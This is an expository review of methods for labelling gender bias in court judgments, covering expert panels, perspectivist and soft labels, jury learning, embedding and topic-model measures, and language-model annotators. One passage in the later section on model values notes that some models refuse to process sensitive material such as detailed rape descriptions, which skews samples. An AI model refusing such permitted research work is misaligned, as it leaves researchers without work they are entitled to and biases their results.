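The new code will probably be used often. Greenfield and Babcock (2026) report in *Sex on Trial* that 85% of the 48 people in their study of women's death sentences had been convicted of killing someone they knew, most often a partner or a child in their care. With a separate code, researchers can count factual accounts of such crimes apart from attacks on the defendant as a mother. But annotators must still decide which passages are factual, which the three lawyers had struggled to do. Wen-Yi and colleagues don't report a second round of annotation under the new rules or a classifier trained on the results, so nobody yet knows whether the changes made the labels more consistent.

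### How much the lawyers' agreement proves

All three reviewers had worked for the defence. The paper doesn't name them, but two of its lawyer coauthors, Greenfield and Babcock, represent Brenda Andrew. An Oklahoma court sentenced her to death after prosecutors presented evidence about her affairs and her underwear. Babcock has spent 30 years defending the rights of people sentenced to death, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Discussions with DPIC*. Nobody on the panel had the job of arguing, as a prosecutor might have, that "manipulative" is a fair description of a woman who talked someone else into committing murder.

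Wen-Yi and colleagues disclose the lawyers' background and say that the classifier gave the panel another perspective. One lawyer said that the classifier's disagreement with the earlier annotator "helps remind me that I may have my own biases". This is only a partial answer, because the classifier learned from the assistants, who had learned the themes from lawyers on the team. It can flag overlooked passages that fit those themes, but it is unlikely to reveal that a theme is misconceived.

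The lawyers' decisions are better evidence of their independence. They rejected half of the passages that only the assistants had marked as hypersexualisation, and accepted none that only the classifier had flagged. Lawyers determined to find bias would probably have accepted more, although the classifier's passages weren't a demanding test because so many were off topic.

Of the passages the assistants left unmarked, the lawyers saw only those the classifier scored highest, so the 16 out of 22 for emotions can't be used to estimate how often the assistants missed something. The rate would probably have been lower among lower-scoring passages. Nobody reviewed the passages on which the classifier and the assistant agreed, so any stereotype that both missed stayed unlabelled. Wen-Yi and colleagues acknowledge that what annotators left out is much harder to check than what they marked, and suggest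 that this may partly explain why the lawyers preferred recall to precision.

The classifier did find passages that random selection would have missed. Sentences about the defendant's emotions are so rare that 22 unmarked passages picked at random would probably have contained very few. But the study didn't compare the classifier with a second human reader, who might have found just as many and whose disagreements with the first reader would also have given the lawyers something to discuss.

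The lawyers also had less information than the assistants they were correcting. One assistant, who had read a whole trial, marked an exchange about rings, earrings and credit cards as part of a portrait of a greedy woman. The lawyers, who saw only the excerpt, rejected the mark and said they would need to know more about the case to understand it. The assistant may well have been right. The lawyers complained that they had lost the context and couldn't go back and revise a decision when they noticed a recurring theme. Wen-Yi and colleagues treat these as problems that better software could fix, but until then they are a good reason not to assume that the panel's label is correct.

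The study also never tested directly whether expert labels are stable. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that projects should measure this by asking the same annotator to label the same items again. Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024), in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, had eight law students mark features such as obligations and exceptions in 200 legal provisions, then label 20 of them again later. On conditional rules, one student agreed well with two others, with chance-corrected scores of 0.71 and 0.79, but scored −0.08 against that student's own earlier labels, slightly worse than chance. Twenty provisions is a small sample, and students may be less consistent than experienced lawyers. Still, the result supports the claim that one careful reading isn't enough, even in a task that leaves far less room for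 personal values than labelling gender bias does.

### Whether consensus hides dissent

The three lawyers gave one joint answer for each passage, and the published results don't include their individual opinions from before the discussion. An accepted label could mean that all three agreed at once or that one of them gave in during the discussion. Appeal courts also decide cases by discussion, but a judge who disagrees with the decision can publish a dissent. The undecided option, which the lawyers used for 14 of the 116 passages, preserves some information about disagreement. It doesn't show how they divided on those passages or whether any of them had doubts about the other 102.

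Van Dijck and colleagues tried to get the benefits of revision without the social pressure. They told their annotators where they had disagreed, but not what the others had chosen, and asked them to reconsider alone. Agreement rose for most categories, including prohibitions, where it went from 0.49 to 0.71. One researcher then acted as arbiter and corrected the remaining conflicts, which raised agreement on prohibitions to 0.98. The team suspected that the arbiter had imposed a personal reading of the guideline and overridden genuine disagreements along with mistakes. A persuasive panel member could do the same without anyone noticing.

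A different panel might also reach a different consensus. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, warn that high agreement doesn't guarantee that labels are valid or that others could reproduce them. According to *Annotators-in-the-loop* (Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues, 2023), earlier work on dialogue systems by Lee, DeLucia and colleagues found that pairs of annotators who negotiated a guideline agreed better with each other, but that agreement dropped sharply between members of different pairs. In response, Zanoli and colleagues had their nine annotators, all Italian lawyers, negotiate one guideline together.

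The nine lawyers only had to divide court judgments into sections such as the facts, the reasoning and the decision, but after three meetings they still disagreed about where the reasoning ended and the decision began. Zanoli and colleagues chose not to merge the lawyers' labels into a single correct version. Wen-Yi and colleagues used one panel of three, so they can't say how much of its consensus another panel would share. A second panel that included a former prosecutor could repeat the review in an afternoon.

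Two of the lawyers, Greenfield and Babcock, have since extended the research to all women on death row. They found that prosecutors had used sexualising evidence or arguments in 34 of 48 trials. They and their colleagues coded the closing arguments and the defendants' testimony by hand, then searched the full transcripts for 20 keywords, such as "affair" and "lover", and removed false hits such as "naked eye". They admit that this must have missed some examples. They didn't use a trained classifier, which is perhaps unsurprising, since the lawyers had accepted none of the earlier classifier's suggestions for hypersexualisation.

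## The case for many annotators and recorded disagreement

The three defence lawyers settled on one label for each passage, and the dataset did not record how each of them had first read it. Supporters of perspectivism would have kept those first readings. They collect labels from several people, store each person's label separately and train the classifier on all of them.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, observes that a majority label makes sense when people mostly agree, as they do on whether a photograph contains a bird. They often don't agree on whether a comment is toxic, and they may have good reason not to, because the text is ambiguous or more than one answer is acceptable. Plank calls this human label variation, arguing that the word "disagreement" wrongly implies that the different views can't all hold. Plank counts slips of attention separately, as errors.

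Labeling bias in a judgment seems more like labeling toxicity than identifying birds, because careful readers can disagree about it. Suppose a judge writes, "The complainant went on living with the accused for eight months after the first assault." One reader hears a hint that a real victim would have left. Another sees only a chronology, which the court needs in order to deal with the later assaults. If the gold standard records only one reading, people who see the classifier's results will mistake one group's view for a fact about the courts.

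A majority vote favours whichever group supplied more annotators. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, warn that it can keep minority perspectives out of the data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes further, saying that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. That needn't be true of legal projects, since a panel drawn from a women's rights group would produce a different majority. But the vote still discards the minority's labels, and people who use the resulting labels can't see that anyone disagreed.

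Majority labels can also be inconsistent, as *Dealing with Disagreements* points out. If a project has 30 annotators and five of them label each sentence, two nearly identical sentences can get opposite majority labels because different people read them. Each annotator may have been consistent, but the majority labels don't show that. A classifier trained on those labels has to learn a distinction that isn't in the text.

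*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) goes further and treats disagreement between annotators as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), worth preserving whether or not it improves a classifier. The paper is mainly about the human ratings used to train chatbots. It cites an analysis of two such datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. These figures could be quite different for court judgments.

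### What a three-to-two split teaches the classifier

Suppose five annotators read the sentence about the eight months. Three mark it as biased and two don't. Majority voting turns this into the label "biased", or a target of 1. A soft label keeps the proportions, so the target is 0.6.

During training, the classifier estimates the probability that the sentence is biased, and a formula called cross-entropy measures how far the estimate is from the target:

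loss = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Here q is the target and p is the classifier's estimate. Training adjusts the classifier to make the loss smaller.

| Classifier's estimate | Loss with the majority label (target 1) | Loss with the soft label (target 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more certain, but with the soft label it is lowest at an estimate of 0.6. If the classifier currently estimates 0.8, the majority label will therefore push the estimate up and the soft label will push it down, although both labels come from the same five opinions. The classifier learns from the majority label to treat this sentence as if all five annotators had marked it, and only the soft label teaches it that readers disagree about sentences like this.

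Soft labels are also less sensitive to a single annotator's vote. If one of the three changes her mind, the majority label flips from 1 to 0, while the soft label moves from 0.6 to 0.4.

The difference disappears if the project flags everything above 0.5, because both methods then flag the sentence. To benefit from soft labels, researchers have to use the estimates themselves, perhaps by sending sentences that score between 0.3 and 0.7 to a lawyer. The 0.6 is also only a rough estimate. Even if 80% of all suitable readers would call the sentence biased, about 20% of five-person groups would split three to two in favor of that label.

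Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, tried soft labels on legal texts, using the votes of judges at the European Court of Human Rights. Their classifier read the facts of a case and predicted which of the rights at issue the court had found violated. Training on the vote proportions barely brought its estimates closer to the judges' votes (the average gap went from 26.2 to 25.8 points out of 100). Its F1 score fell from 68.0 to 65.2 overall, and from 53.7 to 46.2 on the split votes alone. These results are discouraging, but only about 7% of the votes in the dataset were split, so the classifier had few examples of disagreement to learn from. Annotators looking for gender bias would probably split more often.

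### Predicting each annotator, and choosing a jury

A soft label doesn't show which annotators disagreed. If two annotators saw no bias in a text, they may be the same two every time, or the only two with courtroom experience.

Multi-annotator models keep this information. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes a common design in which a shared part of the model converts the sentence into numbers and a separate output for each annotator predicts that person's label. Training compares each output only with the labels that annotator gave, so no annotator has to label every text. For a new sentence, the five outputs might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.56, much like a soft label, but a researcher can also see which two annotators would probably disagree with the rest. Separate outputs become impractical with thousands of annotators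 who each label a few texts. Newer models instead learn a short list of numbers to represent each annotator and combine it with the text.

A method can keep individual labels without being perspectivist. An older family of models, which goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, uses those labels to estimate each annotator's reliability and infer one true answer. Such a model might well give the two dissenters low reliability estimates.

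Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the user decide whose predicted labels count. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer trains a model to predict how each annotator in the dataset would label a new text.
2. The user sets the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men, or a certain number of seats for each political affiliation.
3. The program draws matching annotators at random, predicts each one's label and averages the results. It repeats this with many different draws.
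4. The program reports the median of those averages and shows how the jurors voted. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the annotators in a large toxicity dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of annotators therefore matters, but this result doesn't show that the new classifications were better.

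For court decisions, an explicit jury of annotators would give critics a specific choice to dispute. It would also let researchers try different juries until they liked the result, so they should choose the jury before seeing any output.

The predicted votes are also less accurate for the people this method is meant to help. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, none of them legal. The more an annotator disagreed with the others, the worse the algorithms predicted that annotator's labels. The effect was modest, with each standard deviation of extra disagreement adding about 0.025 to an error measure that runs from 0 to 1. The algorithms did not do significantly better on annotators who had labelled more texts, so asking dissenters for more labels may not help much.

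Xu and Jurgens warn that a model's predictions may also reflect stereotypes when it relies on demographic groups and has little data about some of them. This is especially awkward when the task is to label gender bias. If a program predicts that an annotator will see bias because she is a woman, it is doing roughly what Cook and Cusack define as stereotyping. For this reason, Gordon and colleagues predict the judgments of individuals rather than groups, but their model still uses group membership as one of its inputs.

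Some recorded disagreement is error. According to Xu and Jurgens, Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Plank accepts that separating errors from real variation is an unsolved problem. A project can begin to separate them by asking annotators to recheck their own labels, as in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*.

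### What legal datasets do with disagreement

Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, reviewed how legal datasets were made and found that every one had removed all traces of disagreement between annotators, even though arguing about the meaning of texts is part of lawyers' work. The publications often contained little information about how the first labels were turned into the gold standard, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the labels are.

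*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) still reduced disagreements to a single label. Annotators marked types of argument in court decisions, and whenever they disagreed, a more senior expert picked one of the labels they had proposed, so at least two people approved each label. The researchers thought the annotators disagreed because legal theory is too abstract and imprecise to apply cleanly. If so, the senior expert was sometimes settling a question that the theory leaves open.

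Legal experts can disagree widely about which words in a case support a prediction. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) kept the separate answers of two human rights lawyers who read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each right that the applicant said the state had violated, the lawyers predicted the outcome and marked the words that supported their prediction. Their average agreement on those words, corrected for chance, was only 0.24, and agreement ranged from −0.03 to 0.56 across 76 pairings of a case with a right.

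Much of this disagreement seems to have come from gaps in the task. The lawyers agreed less when the complaint concerned the right to a fair trial, which has many parts, because the instructions didn't say which part was at issue. They also agreed less when the court's database had left out a secondary complaint. Keeping both sets of marks is useful because it exposes such gaps. But better instructions would remove some of the disagreement, and that part doesn't reflect a difference in values.

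### Whether a legal duty can depend on a vote

A lawyer could object that perspectivists are asking the wrong question, because a court's duty not to stereotype is the same whoever reads the judgment. A judge who uses the breadwinner argument has relied on a stereotype even if four out of five annotators accept the argument.

On this view, a soft label is no improvement on a majority vote, since a judge can't be 60% in breach of a duty. Jury learning looks even worse, because the woman in the case and the judge who decided it are each entitled to a single standard. An advocacy group could choose a jury that finds bias in most judgments, a justice ministry could choose one that finds almost none, and both could present the result as the output of the same classifier.

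Perspectivists can accept the single standard and still keep every label, because people who agree on a rule may dispute whether a sentence breaks it. Xu, Santosh and Plank note that courts issue one binding ruling and still record the dissents. The judges in the split-vote study were all applying the same Convention. On this reading, 0.6 measures how far readers agree that the sentence breaches the standard, though the judge either breached it or did not.

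*Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, also suggests that a written standard leaves room for dispute. They had 27 law students apply a written model of the right to a fair trial to the court's legal reasoning. The students' chance-corrected agreement was 0.57, which is respectable but far from complete. A second group of students, who predicted outcomes from the facts alone, reached only about 0.25. That group had a different task and less training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the written model.

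The reply seems right for the sentence about the eight months, but it works less well for the breadwinner argument, where annotators may be rejecting the standard itself. It also gives up part of the perspectivist case. If the standard is fixed, some annotators have misapplied it, and a later reader needs all the annotators' reasons as well as their labels to work out which ones did. A lawyer would preserve a dissent because it might turn out to be correct, not because variation is valuable in itself.

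A project could publish one agreed label for each passage, along with every annotator's original label and a sentence of explanation. Plank asks projects to release individual labels, even if they can do so for only a small part of their data. A panel like the one in the US study would have to write down its three answers before the discussion starts.

### Survivors and litigants as annotators

Gordon and colleagues suggest that juries labelling toxic comments might give a central place to women and Black people, who are common targets of online harassment. Similarly, people whom courts have stereotyped should help to label judgments. The projects in Brazil, the Pacific and the United States recruited researchers, lawyers, students and advocates. A survivor of domestic violence may know from experience why someone stays for eight months, and may notice an insinuation that a lawyer misses.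 Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. Community members' labels may differ without being more accurate, though, and nobody seems to have made the comparison for court judgments.

Affected people who work as annotators would spend hours reading detailed accounts of rape and assault, and the records contain private information about other families. Litigants shouldn't label their own cases. Litigants also include accused men and both parents in a custody dispute, so a project that invites "affected people" has to say which ones. Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend recruiting annotators as for a survey, by defining a target population and setting quotas. This is a good way to find out what a population thinks, but it doesn't settle whose reading should count when the question is whether a court broke the law.

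Benatti and colleagues' warning about "participation washing" applies here too, because the voting rule can make participation token even when everyone means well. Suppose a project adds one survivor to four lawyers and takes the majority label. Her label matters only when the lawyers split two to two. If each lawyer independently has a 10% chance of marking a given sentence, they split this way about 5% of the time. With a soft label, her answer always moves the target by 0.2. A jury could give survivors more seats, but a program would predict their votes, probably less accurately for those who often dissent.

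In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) have a language model play a "sexism victim", a legal expert and other roles when their classifier is unsure about a social media post. They say they don't mean to simulate a faithful panel of experts. The method improved scores on two collections of sexist posts, but a court project that used it would not have consulted any survivors.

Survivors would have more influence if they helped write the annotation guideline. A rule about how to treat remarks on a woman's decision to stay would affect every such sentence in the collection, and lawyers could still check the rule against the court's legal duties.

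## The case for automatic measures and language models

Expert coders, panels and juries of annotators all read passages one at a time, which is slow and often inconsistent. Some researchers do without labels and measure how judges write about men and women across a whole body of law. Others keep the written guideline but have a language model apply it.

A measure of a whole collection of judgments can reveal patterns that an annotator could not mark in any single passage. Suppose judges mention housework in 30% of their descriptions of mothers and 3% of their descriptions of fathers. Each mention might be relevant to its case, so an annotator would have no reason to mark it, but the gap would still need an explanation. Anyone with the same judgments and program can also check the result.

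### How a list of words becomes a bias score

The usual method starts with word embeddings. A program gives each word in the collection a vector (a list of numbers) and adjusts the vectors until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Salary" and "wages" end up close together because judges use them in similar sentences. Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

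The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) then compares a list of words on some theme, such as employment, with words for women and words for men. In its simplest form:

score = average similarity to the female words − average similarity to the male words

A negative score means that the theme is closer to the male words. In an invented example, four employment words score −0.12 for "office", −0.04 for "salary", +0.03 for "career" and +0.07 for "professional". Their average is −0.015, so employment leans slightly towards men. If the researcher leaves out "office", the average rises to +0.02 and employment leans towards women.

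In *Sexism in the Judiciary*, Baker Gillis (2021) measured gender bias in 6.7 million US state court decisions and got a score that changed with the word list. She took eight employment words from one influential paper and a list of gender words from another, and got a score of −0.03. This is well within the normal range for the collection, where common words averaged about −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.074. When she used only some of the employment words, the score changed to +0.013. The gender words were also a problem because many of them ("mother", "son", "aunt") are family words, which probably keeps them away from employment words whatever their gender.

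Baker Gillis traces the inconsistent results to inconsistent definitions of bias. Researchers choose their word lists by intuition, seldom explain their choices, and use different lists for what they call the same bias. Two papers on "employment bias" may therefore measure different things.

Her solution is to let the judgments supply the words:

1. A program sorts sentences by whether they are about a man or a woman, using pronouns and first names.
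2. It compares how often each word appears in the two groups, with a correction for rare words, and keeps the 250 most male and the 250 most female words.
3. The researcher groups these 500 words by theme, or an algorithm does so by putting words with similar vectors together.
4. WEAT gives each group a score.

Employment now scored −0.19 and family +0.22, about 2.5 and 3 standard deviations from the average word. Within each list, every word leaned toward the same gender. The algorithm also produced groups of words that a researcher might not have thought to test. One female group included "unchaste", "seduced" and "lewd", and another included "feeble" and "weak", while a male group included "shot", "drunk" and "fight". The best argument for the method is probably that it can direct legal scholars to language they weren't looking for.

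The new lists are more consistent partly because she took all the employment words from the 250 words most associated with men. The test therefore had almost no chance of finding an employment word that was neutral or associated with women. The scores show that judges use some employment words mostly about men, but not how gendered the language of employment is overall.

Baker Gillis defines gender bias as a "measurable asymmetry in language" about men and women, which is much broader than Cook and Cusack's definition of stereotyping. Such an asymmetry can reflect who held which jobs. A judge in 1930 who wrote about a foreman's salary was usually writing about a man because most foremen were men. To allow for this, she compared the scores with women's share of the workforce over the past century. They moved closely together (R² was about 0.88 for employment, where 1 is a perfect fit), and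 after 1980 the employment score stayed near zero. She was looking for bias stronger than the real-world gap between men and women, but a score that shrinks at the same rate as that gap is weak evidence of such bias. Any two steady trends over a century will also fit each other well.

### Twenty years of Australian parenting judgments

Family courts allow a fairer comparison because in most parenting cases the same judge describes both a mother and a father in the same judgment. In *Diversity on the bench*, Akand, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied 2,530 Australian judgments from 2001 to 2021. Most of the team works at the University of New South Wales (UNSW).

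The team wanted the judges' own words about each parent's capacity to care for a child. A program removed quoted reports and earlier decisions, then kept the judge's first-person paragraphs from cases that used "capacity", "able" or a similar word. It split these paragraphs into about 103,000 sentences and clauses and sorted them by which parent they described. More than half mentioned both parents or neither, and the team left them out. The rest became 4,330 documents, each containing what a judge had written about one parent in one case.

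The team then used structural topic modelling, which doesn't need a word list for each kind of bias. The program finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. It then tests whether that share varies with the gender of the parent, the gender of the judge and the year. The researchers named the 12 topics by hand. In eight of them, the share differed between mothers and fathers:

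| Topic | Share for mothers compared with fathers (percentage points) | Some of its distinctive words |
|---|---|---|
| Decision making and care for child | +16.1 | mother, accept mother |
| Father's time, capacity and engagement | −15.7 | father, spend time father |
| Finances and liability for child support | −9.1 | husband, income |
| Marital finance and property | +8.7 | wife, contribution |
| Evidence and cross-examination | +1.4 | witness, expert |
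| Co-parenting arrangements | −1.3 | school, weekend |
| Risk, abuse and family violence | −1.1 | unacceptable risk, harm |
| Compliance with court orders | +1.1 | contravention, excuse |

Akand and colleagues conclude that judges focus on mothers as carers and on fathers as providers. But the four largest gaps are in topics whose distinctive words include "mother", "father", "wife" or "husband". Documents made up of sentences about mothers will use "mother" more often, so these gaps partly reflect how the team sorted the sentences. In the other four topics, the gap is 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

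Chance can't explain most of the results. The team tested 48 possible effects and counted those with a p-value below 0.1. About five would have passed by chance alone, but 27 passed. Individual results near the threshold are less secure. The gap for compliance with court orders had a p-value of 0.099. The team takes it as a sign that judges hold mothers to a higher standard, but it may instead reflect where children live. Most Australian children live mainly with their mother after a separation, as the paper notes, and the parent a child lives with is more likely to be accused of blocking contact.

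Setting the baseline also requires a value judgment, which the topic model can't provide. The figures in the table compare mothers with fathers before male judges, but a different reference group would leave the gaps between groups the same. The more important choice is how large a gap to expect from an unbiased court. One possible standard is equal attention to each parent's finances, and another is attention in proportion to what each parent earned or did before the separation. Akand and colleagues face the same question when they report that mothers have sole responsibility for the children in 27% of separated families and fathers in 2%. Some people see bias against fathers in those figures, while the team points to the unequal division of childcare before the separation.

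Sorting sentences by parent also discarded direct comparisons between the parents, where a reader would probably look for bias first. The team gives the example "He is not as impressive a witness as is the mother", which the program left out because it mentions both parents.

The clearest examples in the paper came from reading judgments. In one, the court accepted that a father did little homework supervision because he wanted to spend quality time with his child. In another, it credited a father with care that his new wife provided. The UNSW press release *AI reveals gender bias in family courts* lists praise for fathers' limited involvement among the study's results, though the paper supports this with individual cases and not with the topic model. In the release, San Roque, one of the researchers, says the team used AI to uncover "the biases we knew existed". The team therefore expected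 to find bias when it named the topics and interpreted the gaps, though feminist legal scholars may well have been right about those biases.

The study found differences between judges that someone reading a few dozen cases would have missed. Female judges gave more space than male judges to child support (by 3.3 percentage points for fathers) and to co-parenting arrangements (by 2.3 points). The researchers couldn't tell whether these differences affected the outcomes of cases.

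### Giving the guideline to a language model

Association measures describe a collection as a whole, so an advocate who wants to know which judgments contain a stereotype still needs labels. A language model can supply them by applying the same instructions to every judgment, and it doesn't tire, whereas the assistants who read the US capital trials probably did. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) cites research in which detailed codebooks significantly improved models' labelling, so the long guidelines that legal experts have already written should help.

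A model also makes it practical to test a disputed rule. If lawyers disagree about whether credit for community service belongs in a study of gender discrimination, the project can use the model to label every case under both versions of the guideline and report how much the results change. Human coders, who need an hour per case, could hardly do this for thousands of decisions.

ICAAD's tool, ImpartialAI, classifies each sentencing decision against more than 50 variables in seconds and links every output to the passage in the judgment that supports it. Lawyers validate the output, and the model makes no final decisions. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI to advance human rights* reports that MIT Sloan students tested whether a model could extract the variables with "sufficient accuracy", using data from more than 3,000 hours of manual review. Neither ICAAD's project page nor MIT Sloan's account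 gives an accuracy figure. One overall figure wouldn't be very informative, because recording whether a judge cited a medical report is much easier than deciding whether the judge relied on a stereotype.

Hayton, Quinlan and Sayer (2026), in *Scratching the Surface*, carried out a similar task for the campaign group Right to Equality, looking for victim-blaming language in English and Welsh family court judgments. They used ViDA, a model that herEthical AI was developing to detect such language. Three annotators had agreed on labels for part of the data, and against those labels ViDA had a precision of 85% and a recall of 52%.

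ViDA missed 42 passages, which at that recall implies a test set of only about 90 victim-blaming passages. Four of the 42 were obvious cases, which Hayton and colleagues take as evidence that the model finds most obvious victim-blaming. They may be right, but they don't report how many obvious passages the test contained. According to early statistics, the model did better at picking out whole judgments, flagging something in over 95% of those where annotators found victim-blaming. In the main phase, though, the annotators could see the model's highlights as they read, which may have brought their labels closer to the model's.

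Lawyers who validate a model's output by checking only the flagged passages will remove false alarms, but they won't find what the model missed. With a recall of 52%, that is nearly half of the relevant passages. Hayton and colleagues read the 91 judgments in full and found more victim-blaming than the model did.

### Tests of newer models

Researchers got weak results with GPT-3.5 in 2024, but that model is now several generations old. The most useful recent tests come from outside the courts.

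*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) is perhaps the closest comparison to legal texts, because parliamentary speakers use formal language and often express prejudice politely. Two people labelled speeches for sexism independently, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.34, and then settled their disagreements. Anthropic's model Claude had an agreement of 0.49 with the settled labels. It did better on hostile sexism (0.54) than on benevolent sexism (0.46), which includes the protective, flattering stereotypes that judges may be more likely to use. The model's higher score doesn't prove that it was the better annotator, since each person would probably also agree more with the settled labels, which they helped decide, than with the other person's. But researchers who would trust either person to label alone have little reason to reject the model.

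Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, had GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 label 867 comments about a famous woman as misogyny, gender stereotyping or neutral. An expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.5 matched the expert on 79% of these comments and Grok-4.3 on 73%. After correcting for chance, the agreement scores were 0.60 and 0.53.

For the rest of the dataset, the expert chose labels only for the comments on which the models disagreed. This saves a lot of work, but nobody would have noticed if both models made the same mistake. Only 44 comments were labelled as stereotyping, the category closest to what legal projects look for, so the study provides little evidence of how well the models recognise it. Both models had some trouble telling stereotyping from misogyny.

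### How model and prompt choices change research conclusions

An error rate that looks tolerable can still produce a false finding. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether male or female judges stereotype more, and has 1,000 passages by each group. Each group actually has 200 biased passages, and the model finds 150 of them in both. But it also wrongly flags 80 unbiased passages by men and 120 by women, perhaps because the women in the sample heard more violence cases. The researcher will therefore count 230 biased passages by men and 270 by women. The model classified about 85% of the passages correctly, but the researcher would still find a statistically significant difference by the usual test, even though both groups wrote the same number of biased passages.

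Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science, none of them on court decisions, and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. The conclusions differed about 31% of the time with the best models and about half the time with small ones. Missing a real difference was a more common error than finding a false one.

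The risk varied from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and the framing of issues, with some models and prompts. Finding gender bias seems closer to the second kind of task. Baumann and colleagues had also removed the texts on which human annotators disagreed. A gender bias project that did the same would lose many of its most important passages. The newest models they tested were GPT-4o and Qwen 3, and they found better models carried less risk. The figure for 2026 models is therefore probably lower, though nobody can assume it is close to zero.

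A dishonest researcher could easily get a desired result by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 68% of the real differences, some combination reversed the direction. As with juries of annotators, researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt before they see any results. Baumann and colleagues recommend that they register this choice in advance and report every combination they tried.

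They also found that 100 human labels used alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. Such a small sample will miss many real differences, but the labels a lawyer produces in a few days may be safer evidence for a claim that a court is biased than 100,000 automatic labels.

Careful prompting doesn't solve the problem. Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain. But it can matter a great deal for a single task: in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), a model's accuracy at sorting questions by type ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 depending on how researchers worded the prompt.

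### Whose values the model applies

A language model still reflects the values of the people who wrote the guideline and chose the examples. In one judgment in the Right to Equality study, the judge described the father as "rather calmer" and the mother as "a little more emotional", then added that this reflected their personalities more than the quality of their evidence. The annotators marked the passage as stereotyping. Other lawyers might have accepted the judge's explanation, but a model trained on this label will learn to flag similar remarks.

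The definition of sexism in a prompt affects which texts a language model labels as sexist. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on Arabic texts, using either a gender-neutral definition or the one the human annotators had used, which covered only sexism against women. With the annotators' definition, the model made about 13% fewer false positives and found nearly the same share of the sexist texts. Many of the extra false positives under the neutral definition were criticism of men. Whoever writes the prompt therefore makes a value judgment about whether such criticism counts as sexism.

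But even with the annotators' own definition, GPT-5.6 Terra labelled 25–30% more texts as sexist than the annotators did. The annotators may have missed some of these. The rest suggest that the model learned a threshold in training that the prompt only partly overrides. Different models can also err in opposite directions. When *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compared two open models, Zephyr and Mistral, on hate speech, one flagged too little and the other too much. A court could therefore look fair or prejudiced depending on which model a researcher chose.

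These leanings are harder to examine than a human annotator's. A project can ask a lawyer why she marked a passage and what cases she has worked on, but a model's explanation may not describe what produced its label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change their models without telling users, so the same prompt could give different labels a few months later. Some models also refuse to process sensitive material. If they refuse more often when a judgment describes a rape in detail, the study will lose some of the cases it most needs. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) describes this kind of bias.

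Researchers can at least reveal a model's leanings by running a second model on the same texts. *Two Wrongs, No Right* recommends comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt before estimating how common something is. A legal project could send lawyers the passages on which the models differ, along with a random sample of those on which they agree, since both models may make the same mistakes.

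## Which statements count as gender bias

The labels reflect the guideline's definition of bias, whether a lawyer or a language model assigns them. The projects in Brazil, the Pacific and the United States define bias so differently that the same sentence could be labeled biased in one dataset and unbiased in another, even if no annotator made a mistake.

### Three working definitions

Benatti and colleagues call a judge's statement biased if it rests on a perception of gendered features rather than on evidence, results or statute. "Results" is the least clear of these terms, but it probably means the effects of the violence, since the definition follows a point about CEDAW. Under CEDAW, violence can count as gender-based because of its effects, without proof that the attacker meant to discriminate. To apply the definition, annotators need to know what evidence and law the judge had, which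 a judgment may not fully report.

ICAAD's coders look for contentious factors, the types of argument that ICAAD thinks courts should not accept. They count the cases where such an argument comes up ("nearly 80%", in ICAAD's summary) separately from those where it affected the court's sentence ("over 50%").

The choice between these two counts can change which country looks better. Of the seven countries, Fiji has the lowest rate of cases in which anyone raised a contentious factor. In Kiribati, someone raised one in 76.9% of cases, but Kiribati has the lowest rate of cases in which a factor reduced the sentence (29.5%, compared with 39.5% in Fiji).

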